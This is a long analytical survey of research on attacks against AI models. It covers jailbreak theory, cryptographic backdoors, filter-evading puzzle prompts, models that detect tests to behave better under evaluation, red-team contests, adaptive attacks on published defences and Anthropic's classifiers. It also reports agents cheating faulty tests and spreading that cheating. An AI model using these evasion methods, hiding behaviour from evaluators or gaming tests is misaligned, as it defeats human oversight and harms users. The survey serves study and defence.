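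This audit doesn't show that alignment benchmarks ignore attackers, because none of its eight dimensions concerns attackers. The other six cover a model's handling of unclear requests, its memory over a conversation, its shared understanding with the user, the work of repairing misunderstandings, its adaptation to the individual, and the realism of the workflow. A benchmark full of jailbreaks could score zero on all eight. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a different rubric would have produced a different audit. If anything, the rubric is an example of what the national-security analysts object to, because the researchers behind it want evaluation to be closer to deployment but have in mind a user who is confused or needs help, and is always honest.

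The audit's sample is also small and mixed. It has sixteen benchmarks, while *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. The sixteen include general tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU-Pro, and only one, SafetyBench, has "safety" in its name. It has 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as illegal behaviour and personal harm. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a model recognises what is unsafe. Other benchmarks test whether the model acts on that knowledge under attack.

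Some benchmarks do test models against attackers. JailbreakBench, for example, has a fixed set of harmful requests, a public collection of attacks and standard threat models, so two teams who report results on it have assumed the same attacker. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, points out that jailbreak benchmarks and ordinary safety benchmarks are hard to combine. When jailbreak researchers also test a model without an attack, they judge its answers by a definition of harm written for their own study. A developer therefore can't measure the effect of an attack by subtracting a model's score on a jailbreak benchmark from its score on an ordinary safety benchmark. Adding hostile prompts to an existing safety benchmark isn't enough either, because the choice of attacks and the method of scoring also have to change.

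### Funding rules and research agendas

The clearest case of safety researchers being told to assume a benign environment is a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In February 2023, NSF announced a $20 million programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two philanthropic funders. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists several kinds of proposal that the programme will not fund, and the list ends with "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope".

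The exclusion matters more because one of the programme's partners, Open Philanthropy, is the philanthropic funder that safety papers at the three conferences acknowledge most often, in 120 papers against 10 for the next. The programme did ask for evidence from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic) operating environments" and for resilience to "unknown unknowns". The failures it wanted to prevent included a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is effectively misalignment. Applicants also had to state the assumptions about the environment that their safety claims depended on. But a researcher could meet all these conditions without considering sabotage, by building a system that copes with storms, sensor faults and its own bad objectives.

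The exclusion could reflect a division of labour, because another part of the US government was already paying for the excluded work. Qi and colleagues compare the NSF programme with GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), which DARPA had announced four years earlier. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), programme manager Hava Siegelmann said that researchers had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities". The announcement gives the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit.

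Existing defences worked only against particular attacks, so GARD's researchers were to look for defences against broad categories of attack, beginning with images, and test them in realistic scenarios. DARPA's *GARD* page lists the programme's tools, including a platform for repeatable tests of defences and a set of pictures for studying printed patches that fool object detectors. Researchers from IBM, Google and the University of Chicago helped build them.

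DARPA's announcement calls the problem an "acute safety challenge", and Siegelmann wanted machine learning to be "safe and incapable of being deceived". The standards institute NIST, by contrast, lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 risk framework. Qi and colleagues note that NIST refers readers to transport and healthcare for safety, and to its own cybersecurity framework for security.

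Two well-known research agendas differ on whether AI safety includes defending against attackers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, is about accidents. Its five problems are harmful side effects (such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase), reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designer didn't intend), oversight when feedback is expensive, safe exploration, and inputs unlike those seen in training. None of the five requires anyone to intend harm. The paper acknowledges security as a closely related field but leaves it out of scope. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, includes much of that field, treating resistance to adversarial attack and the detection of planted backdoors as safety problems alongside alignment.

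The national-security objection describes the 2016 agenda fairly well and the 2021 agenda badly. Agendas also affect the paper counts, because researchers have to choose categories before they sort papers. Delaney and colleagues drew their categories partly from both agendas. If they had used only the 2016 agenda, they would have had no obvious category for a paper about jailbreaks.

### What a topic label leaves out

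The counts do not show whether the same people do both kinds of work. The totals would be the same if every researcher spent a third of their time on attacks or if a third of researchers worked only on attacks and never spoke to the rest. In the second case, the people who design alignment training might never learn how attackers defeat it. The cluster that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found is some evidence of separation. Qi and colleagues also cite a 2021 workshop on security and safety in machine learning whose organisers noted the two communities' different perspectives and called for them to collaborate.

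Measuring how often alignment and security researchers write papers together would test the objection better than another count of topics. If two groups rarely co-author papers, they are probably separate communities, however similar their topics look. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to study another divide, between researchers who work on deceptive or very capable AI and those who work on present harms such as bias.

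Labels also obscure the threat model. "Adversarial robustness" covers attackers with very different, often unrealistic, powers. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) found that most older studies gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, although real attackers usually see only its outputs. Researchers also tended to attack a model on its own instead of the larger system around it, and to allow only changes too small for a person to notice, though real attackers face no such limit. Some of these assumptions make the attacker too strong and others make it too weak, so a large number of such papers doesn't guarantee that anyone has studied the attacker an army or a bank would face.

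A paper about attacks does not necessarily help anyone defend against them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examined the papers cited in 37 surveys of AI security and argues that researchers may have too little incentive to work on defences compared with attacks. It acknowledges that its evidence may not represent alignment research.

The labels can also mislead in the other direction. A paper filed under alignment training may include jailbreaks in its training data, and one filed under scalable oversight may assume that the model is trying to deceive its supervisor. Readers have to check how the experiments worked to find out which attacker, if any, a paper assumes, so a classifier that sees only the title and abstract will often miss it.

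## What theory says about guarantees against a determined attacker

A theorem about attacks has to specify exactly what the attacker can do, and you can rarely tell this from a paper's topic label. Three groups of computer scientists have proved limits on how well a developer can protect an AI model. The attackers they consider are a user who writes prompts, a supplier who trains the model, and a user whose prompts have to get past a filter. Two of the papers present their results as limits on alignment, so some alignment research starts from a determined attacker. Each proof depends on conditions that are easy to leave out of a summary.

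### Drawing out behaviour that training has made rare

Alignment training usually makes bad behaviour less likely without making it impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether a prompt alone can bring it back. They describe a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. It's as if one of two authors were writing the text, and α were the chance that it is the bad one. Each sentence in the prompt is evidence about which author is writing, and the model continues the text based on that evidence.

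A toy example shows how this helps an attacker. Suppose the bad component has a weight of one in a million, and each sentence the attacker adds is ten times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by ten.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, bad to good | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
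| 3 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 100 | 99% |

If the developer trains the model until the initial weight is a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only three more sentences. This is a simplification, because real sentences differ in how much evidence they provide, the factor of ten per sentence is invented, and nobody can identify the components in a real model.

The theorem has three conditions:

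- The weight α is greater than zero.
- Text drawn from the bad component keeps giving it away. On average, each new sentence adds more than some fixed amount β to the logarithm of the odds, however long the text already is.
- The bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt. Wolf and colleagues score sentences from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a behaviour such as politeness, and the bad component's expected score must never rise above some negative number γ.

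If all three hold, then for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. That prompt is at most about (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences long. With Wolf and colleagues' estimates for Meta's Llama models and ε set to 0.1, this bound is between one and seven sentences.

A non-zero probability is only the first condition of the theorem, though people often shorten the result to "anything a model might do, a prompt can make it do". If each sentence in the toy example were 1.1 times as likely under the bad component, the attacker would need about 145 sentences to reach even odds. If that ratio fell towards 1 quickly enough as the text grew, the attacker might never reach even odds. The theorem also doesn't cover a bad component that behaves well under some prompts.

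Some common defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't rule out the attack. If the developer puts a fixed instruction to behave well at the start of every conversation, the prompt length that guarantees the attacker's success grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. If the developer generates n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only (log n)/β extra sentences.

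Wolf and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract its bad component, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used prompts generated by the copy. The original model lost its alignment on the trait "agreeableness" after about three sentences of these prompts. β was about a fifth as large for a version without alignment training. They conjecture that alignment training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

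However, making a chatbot disagreeable is very different from getting it to help build a weapon. The theorem concerns how badly behaved the model's next sentence is, and a model that agrees to give dangerous instructions may still give ones that don't work. The theorem also assumes that the developer doesn't intervene in the model while it is in use, but Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that adjust its internal workings as it runs.

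### Backdoors that inspection can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor that gets any application approved if the requested amount is changed slightly, and sells this information to applicants. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own data, but these checks will almost certainly miss the backdoor.

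The first construction uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The supplier adds such a check to the classifier, which then treats part of every input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally. When an input contains one, the classifier gives whatever answer the supplier wants.

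Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would amount to forging a signature. The proof applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. But someone who reads the classifier's code might notice the signature check, even without being able to trigger it.

The second construction defeats inspectors who have the complete network and its training data, but it works only for certain simple networks whose first layer has random numbers that training doesn't change. The supplier draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret periodic pattern. Adding the secret to any input reverses the classifier's answer. Detecting the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many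 dimensions. A variant for another simple network instead assumes that it is hard to find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

In this second construction, the supplier can run the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and cheat only in choosing the random numbers. The result also undermines certificates of robustness, because an inspector could not distinguish a classifier that resists every small change to its inputs from one that will misclassify any input after the right small change.

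The attack requires control over training, so it is more relevant to the national-security analysts' worry about suppliers and insiders than to jailbreaks. The result does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model, because developers train these models by repeatedly adjusting their initial random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call the second construction a proof of concept.

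Later work extends the idea by hiding encrypted neural networks inside another model's weights. Schneier (2026), in *Hiding Capabilities in AI Models*, reproduces the abstract of an October 2026 paper on this method. The hidden network decrypts and runs only when it receives a secret trigger. Further training, added noise and searches for the trigger all failed to draw out the hidden ability, a small chemistry task standing in for a dangerous one. The paper proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that the ability is hard to elicit or interpret even with full access to the weights, but this does not prove that an inspector can't tell something is there.

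A buyer may be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training procedure, with random numbers that it did not choose alone. This takes considerably more computing, and is much harder to arrange if the buyer is also paying for the supplier's expertise. The buyer could instead average the classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of each input, but this works only if the alterations are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. Briefly retraining the classifier is less dependable, because a supplier can rewrite any network so that further training by the standard method leaves it unchanged.

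All this depends on cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved and that sometimes fail. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic had separately published a quantum attack on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices.

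Goldwasser gives the same assessment in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She co-authored both the backdoor paper and the paper on filters, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The backdoor proof relies on general lattices, not structured ones, so it still stands. If someone broke its assumption, inspectors might be able to detect these backdoors, but encryption that depends on the same problems would no longer be secure.

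### Filters that are weaker than the model

Many companies screen prompts with a program that uses much less computing power than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no such filter can work. They assume that the filter runs significantly faster than the model, that harmless prompts are varied, and that time-lock puzzles exist. Time-lock puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

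In the puzzle they use, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The answer is r^(2^t) mod n. The person who made the puzzle chose n as the product of two primes, and can use those primes to reach the answer by a shortcut. The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the answer to the puzzle unlocks it.
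2. The attacker writes a harmless-looking prompt whose choice of words encodes the puzzle and the encrypted request. If a letter could equally well begin with "Hello" or "Good morning", for example, that choice can carry one bit.
3. The filter sees an ordinary prompt. The encoded bits look random to any program without the time to solve the puzzle.
4. The model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

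The last step is the weak point in applying the result to existing products, because ordinary models don't search their prompts for puzzles. Ball and colleagues describe a theoretical model that does, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. They have proved that unfilterable models exist, but not whether any model in use is one of them. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform, through a flaw that people had considered theoretical. The example is a good reason for caution, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

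Further theorems in the paper cover a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, even a filter with far more computing time than the model can't pick out the harmful prompts. Ball and colleagues also describe a model whose harmful answers can't be told from harmless ones by any efficient filter, even one more powerful than the model, because the harm becomes apparent only once the answer has taken effect in the world.

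A filter that rewrites prompts might do better, since a paraphrase could replace "Hello" with "Good morning" and scramble the message. Ball and colleagues extend their result only to rewrites that a hidden watermark in the text would survive, and they note that fully provable watermarking is still beyond the state of the art.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a different limit on rewriting. If a filter rewrites similar prompts in similar ways and leaves all safe prompts unchanged, it can't make every output safe. Some prompts lie exactly on the boundary of what counts as safe, and the filter has to leave these unchanged too because there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to them. Under a further condition, some unsafe prompts beyond the boundary also get through. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that passes one prompt and blocks an almost identical one, because that filter doesn't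 treat similar prompts similarly.

Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment", so the model itself has to recognise harm. This goes further than their theorems, because their main result does not apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model. They respond that anyone who trusted such a filter could use it instead of the model. But a program may be good at recognising harmful requests without being able to do everything else people want from a model.

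### When the model can recognise a test

If the model is the opponent, it is hard to know what its good behaviour proves. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, February 2026) is about "regime leakage", meaning cues that distinguish evaluation from deployment, such as the format of the prompts or the tools available. A model that picks up these cues could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Harder and more varied attacks would not expose it as long as they still looked like tests. Santos-Grueiro compares such a model to malware that stays inactive when it detects that security analysts are running it in an isolated environment.

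The underlying theorem is in a companion paper, Santos-Grueiro's *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026). It assumes that testers run a finite number of tests and see only the model's behaviour, that this behaviour can depend on cues about testing, and that two models can match on every test yet differ elsewhere. Testers then can't tell from good results which of the two models they have. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the theorem's relevance depends on whether actual models satisfy them. Santos-Grueiro showed that such a model is possible by training a small Llama model to comply when a prompt made the evaluation explicit and to comply less reliably when the prompt only implied one. Santos-Grueiro also stresses that testing remains informative.

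The February paper adds a bound on how much worse a model can behave in deployment than in tests:

gap in expected harm ≤ B√(2I)

B is the greatest harm a single action can do, and I measures how much the interaction reveals about whether it is a test. If B is 1 and I is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.2. If tests and deployment are equally common and the model can always tell them apart, I is about 0.69. The bound is then about 1.18, which is more than the greatest possible harm, so it does not limit the gap. The formula also holds only if the same action counts as equally harmful in both settings. It gives some reassurance when the cues are weak, but it does not show that a model with strong cues will misbehave.

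More adversarial testing fails only to the extent that the model can recognise the tests. Developers can make tests more like real use, or monitor the model once people are using it. Experimenters have measured how often models notice that they are being tested. Santos-Grueiro recommends also examining the model's internal activity for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use, and tried to train that distinction away. In a model from the Qwen family, the training suppressed two planted behaviours but had no effect on a third, writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. In a Llama model, some behaviours disappeared and then came back as the training pressure increased.

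Santos-Grueiro describes the method as "cost shifting" and does not claim that it works against cryptographic hiding. A model that learned to recognise tests through ordinary training may not have cryptographic hiding, but a saboteur could add it.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Proving that a successful attack exists doesn't give an attacker an easy way to find it. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might serve as a guardrail. In the toy example, a limit of four sentences would hold the bad component's weight to about 1%. But even a 1% chance adds up over repeated attempts, so the developer would also need to limit attempts or close the accounts of people who keep trying. A limit that short would also make the model useless for reading documents. Experiments are needed to measure how much effort real attackers need.

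Weaker guarantees are also possible. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each and combines the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attacks become gradually less successful as more characters change, and replaced the guarantee with a probability that the defence will hold. That is useful to a developer who can tolerate a known risk. But it depends on future attacks resembling the two kinds in the study, and an attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to look for a different kind.

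Developers can also limit what a model is able to do, whatever it is persuaded to attempt. If an agent has no access to a company's bank account, no prompt or backdoor can make it transfer money from that account directly. Requiring a person to approve every payment doesn't depend on a filter judging whether text is harmful, which Ball and colleagues show can be infeasible. The person can still make a mistake, and the restriction makes the agent less useful. Such restrictions also do little when the answer itself is harmful, such as working instructions for a weapon.

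## Experiments with human attackers

Alignment researchers who reject the national-security objection can point to red-teaming. That is a good answer only if the attackers in these tests can change tactics when an attack fails and are as determined as those a deployed system would face.

### Early results

In work first published in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to play against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games, although human amateurs could beat it. It won by steering KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. Human experts then learned the method and, without a computer's help, used it to beat Go programs. Even after KataGo was trained against the attack, researchers found new variants that beat it.

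In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked a similar question about language models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They called a model adversarially aligned if it stays helpful and harmless even when a user picks the input most likely to make it misbehave. The automated text attacks of the time mostly failed against aligned chatbots. But this was weak evidence of safety, because the same attacks failed to find harmful inputs that the researchers had already found by brute force. Models that accept images were easy to break with an altered picture. Later that year, Andy Zou, Carlini and others published an automated text attack that worked on several leading chatbots. So some researchers were testing alignment against the worst case within a year of ChatGPT's release.

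### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a fixed collection of attacks that worked on earlier models. An attacker can choose any input in a set S, but the developer tests only a small subset of it. The test can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out, because the worst result in S may be worse than any result in the subset. This gap is larger if the developer has trained the defence on similar attacks. A real attacker can also study the defence before choosing an input.

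To measure this bias, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported that almost no attack succeeded. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack method they expected to work against each defence and adapted it to that defence. In most of these methods, a program proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt.

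| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Remind the model which instructions to trust | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a carefully optimised instruction to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate program to detect attacks | About 90% or more |
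| PIGuard | Uses a separate program to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret | Attackers redirected the model with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The success rates depend on the model as well as the defence. The figures for detectors come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack in most of the same tests. But GPT-5 Mini is also the clearest example of what a fixed test can miss. With no added defence, it resisted every attack in a standard set, but an adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases, typically after about 58 attempts.

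Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants tried to plant instructions that would make an agent misuse tools such as email, and they could watch the agent work and revise their text. At least one person succeeded in every scenario. The automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, while the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, succeeding in 75%, and two did worse.

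Most individual submissions failed, however. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 24% succeeded when the model was protected by PromptGuard and 9% when it wasn't. The difference doesn't show that the detector made the model weaker, since different people may have attacked the two versions and put in different amounts of effort.

The retest left out an important kind of defence, in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text, so hidden instructions in that text can't add a new action to the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped systems of this kind because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. Their results therefore provide a lot of evidence about teaching or filtering a model, but little about restricting what an agent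 can do.

Leo Schwinn and colleagues warned in February 2025 that research on language models risked repeating a decade of work on image classifiers, in which researchers proposed many defences and later tests broke most of them. They called for simpler goals and for results that others could measure, reproduce and compare. Fixed tests are easy to repeat but overstate how well a defence works. Adaptive attacks, whether custom-built or made in a contest, are more realistic, but their results are hard to compare, and Nasr and colleagues caution that their own figures don't rank the twelve defences.

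### Contests to break AI agents

Gray Swan, a company that runs AI security contests, held a much larger one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. The participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. They did not know which model they were attacking. One agent, for example, was a medical assistant that must not show one patient another's records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts heard appeals.

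Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get an agent to break its rules, and over 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model engaged in every type of forbidden behaviour at least once. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a document or a log file, succeeded in 27% of sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Tests that use only typed attacks can therefore miss most of the risk.

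Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt per behaviour produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models, including two that had not been in the contest. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant models were especially likely to work on others, so an attacker can practise on one system and use the results on another. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to break.

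*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a second contest, which used only hidden instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

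If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 8 for a 50% chance of success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 138 against Claude Opus 4.5. The overall rates in the two contests are not evidence of a trend, because the second had different models, participants and rules.

These contests are now held regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection and other leading developers are also sponsoring a three-week public contest to attack agents in the software that customers use. Repeating the contest helps with the problem of fixed tests, because participants can invent attacks after a new model comes out.

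### Cheating that spreads between agents

Participants in these contests attack one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams that read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether cheating spreads within such teams, using 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that passed the test.

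In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could see a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% if honest agents posted warnings.

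No attacker took part, though the experimenters planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The networks show a possible way for a saboteur to corrupt a whole team by compromising one agent. But the cheating helped agents complete their own task, and a saboteur would usually want them to do something that doesn't help with it. Agents were also much less willing to copy cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84) than cheats written by other agents (48 of 84), so an outsider's example might spread poorly.

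The effect also varied by model. When it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. None of the agents in the networks cheated on the second problem. The study is better evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss a failure than evidence of a new method of attack.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested were mostly research projects or small add-ons. Anthropic has put far more effort into stopping its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, one for users' prompts and one for the model's answers. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution, and trained the filters on examples of both that a language model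 generated.

The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of harmful questions in a subject. Making a weapon involves many steps, so a trick that gets one answer is of limited use. Sharma and colleagues have in mind an attacker without expert training, who can't tell whether an answer is correct and so needs reliable, detailed instructions.

Anthropic first tested a prototype filter by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that could get answers to all ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and nobody succeeded. One report looked like a success, but a software fault had let part of an answer through after the filter flagged it. The prototype also refused too many harmless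 requests to be practical.

A more usable version let through 4.4% of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 86% for the same model without filters. Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got at least one answer spent about 3,700 hours in total.

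Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal could learn only by trying to follow the answer. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated its defences.

Further testing found more weaknesses, due partly to the filters examining prompts and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced these filters with one that examines each answer together with its prompt, and then developed versions that needed less computation. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if an attack got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

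| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Version for general use | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The version for general use went through about 1,736 hours of testing. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it needs roughly 1% extra computation, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

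It is less certain that it is also harder to break, because the counts are so small. At the earlier filters' rate of discovery, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The two-stage version is another reason for caution. Its bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

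In February 2026, UK AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an outside test of Anthropic's filters and of the filter on prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute's red team had built a program that found universal jailbreaks for both companies' filters. Each search took several hundred thousand queries and cost about $330 for Anthropic's system and $210 for OpenAI's. UK AISI believes this was the first fully automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's filters.

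The low price does not reflect most of the effort involved. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. The institute also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary account that triggered the filter so often would probably have been closed. The institute told both companies before publishing, withheld details that would help others copy the attack, and recommended looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. Both companies have developed countermeasures.

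The filter remained vulnerable, at least for a time. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published in May 2026, researchers tried the same attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with 25 harmful questions about biology. Anthropic's latest deployed filter failed to block 92% to 100% of the exchanges. Each exchange was judged separately, so the test could not measure any protection that monitoring accounts might add.

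The attack also reduced the models' abilities by less than 5%, so developers can no longer count on a jailbreak to make a model much less competent. Earlier jailbreaks often did, which gave some protection even when the filter failed. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two such jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

### What an attack costs

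If almost every system fails eventually, the attack success rate after unlimited effort can't distinguish a good defence from a poor one. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another that complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both an attack success rate of 100%. Security engineers would instead compare how much work it takes to break each model.

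Their measure counts the arithmetic operations used by the attack, the model and the program that judges the answers. R(λ) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds within λ steps, and C(λ) is the average computing used by that point. Plotting R against C shows the attacker's success rate for a given amount of computing. The researchers also report the smallest C at which R reaches 50%.

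For a family of Qwen models, going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters made a resource-intensive attack require about 20 times the resources by this measure. A less demanding attack, which reuses standard wordings, required only 2.8 times the resources. Its success rate within ten steps barely changed, from 99% to 94%, so an attacker with a choice would use this one.

Safety training also had mixed effects. In another Qwen model, the success rate fell from 98% to 75% for an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt, but rose from 36% to 67% for one that uses the model's internal calculations. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only small models with public weights, and used no attacks designed to overcome a particular defence. Computing costs also leave out the attackers' labour, which for UK AISI's $330 attack took months.

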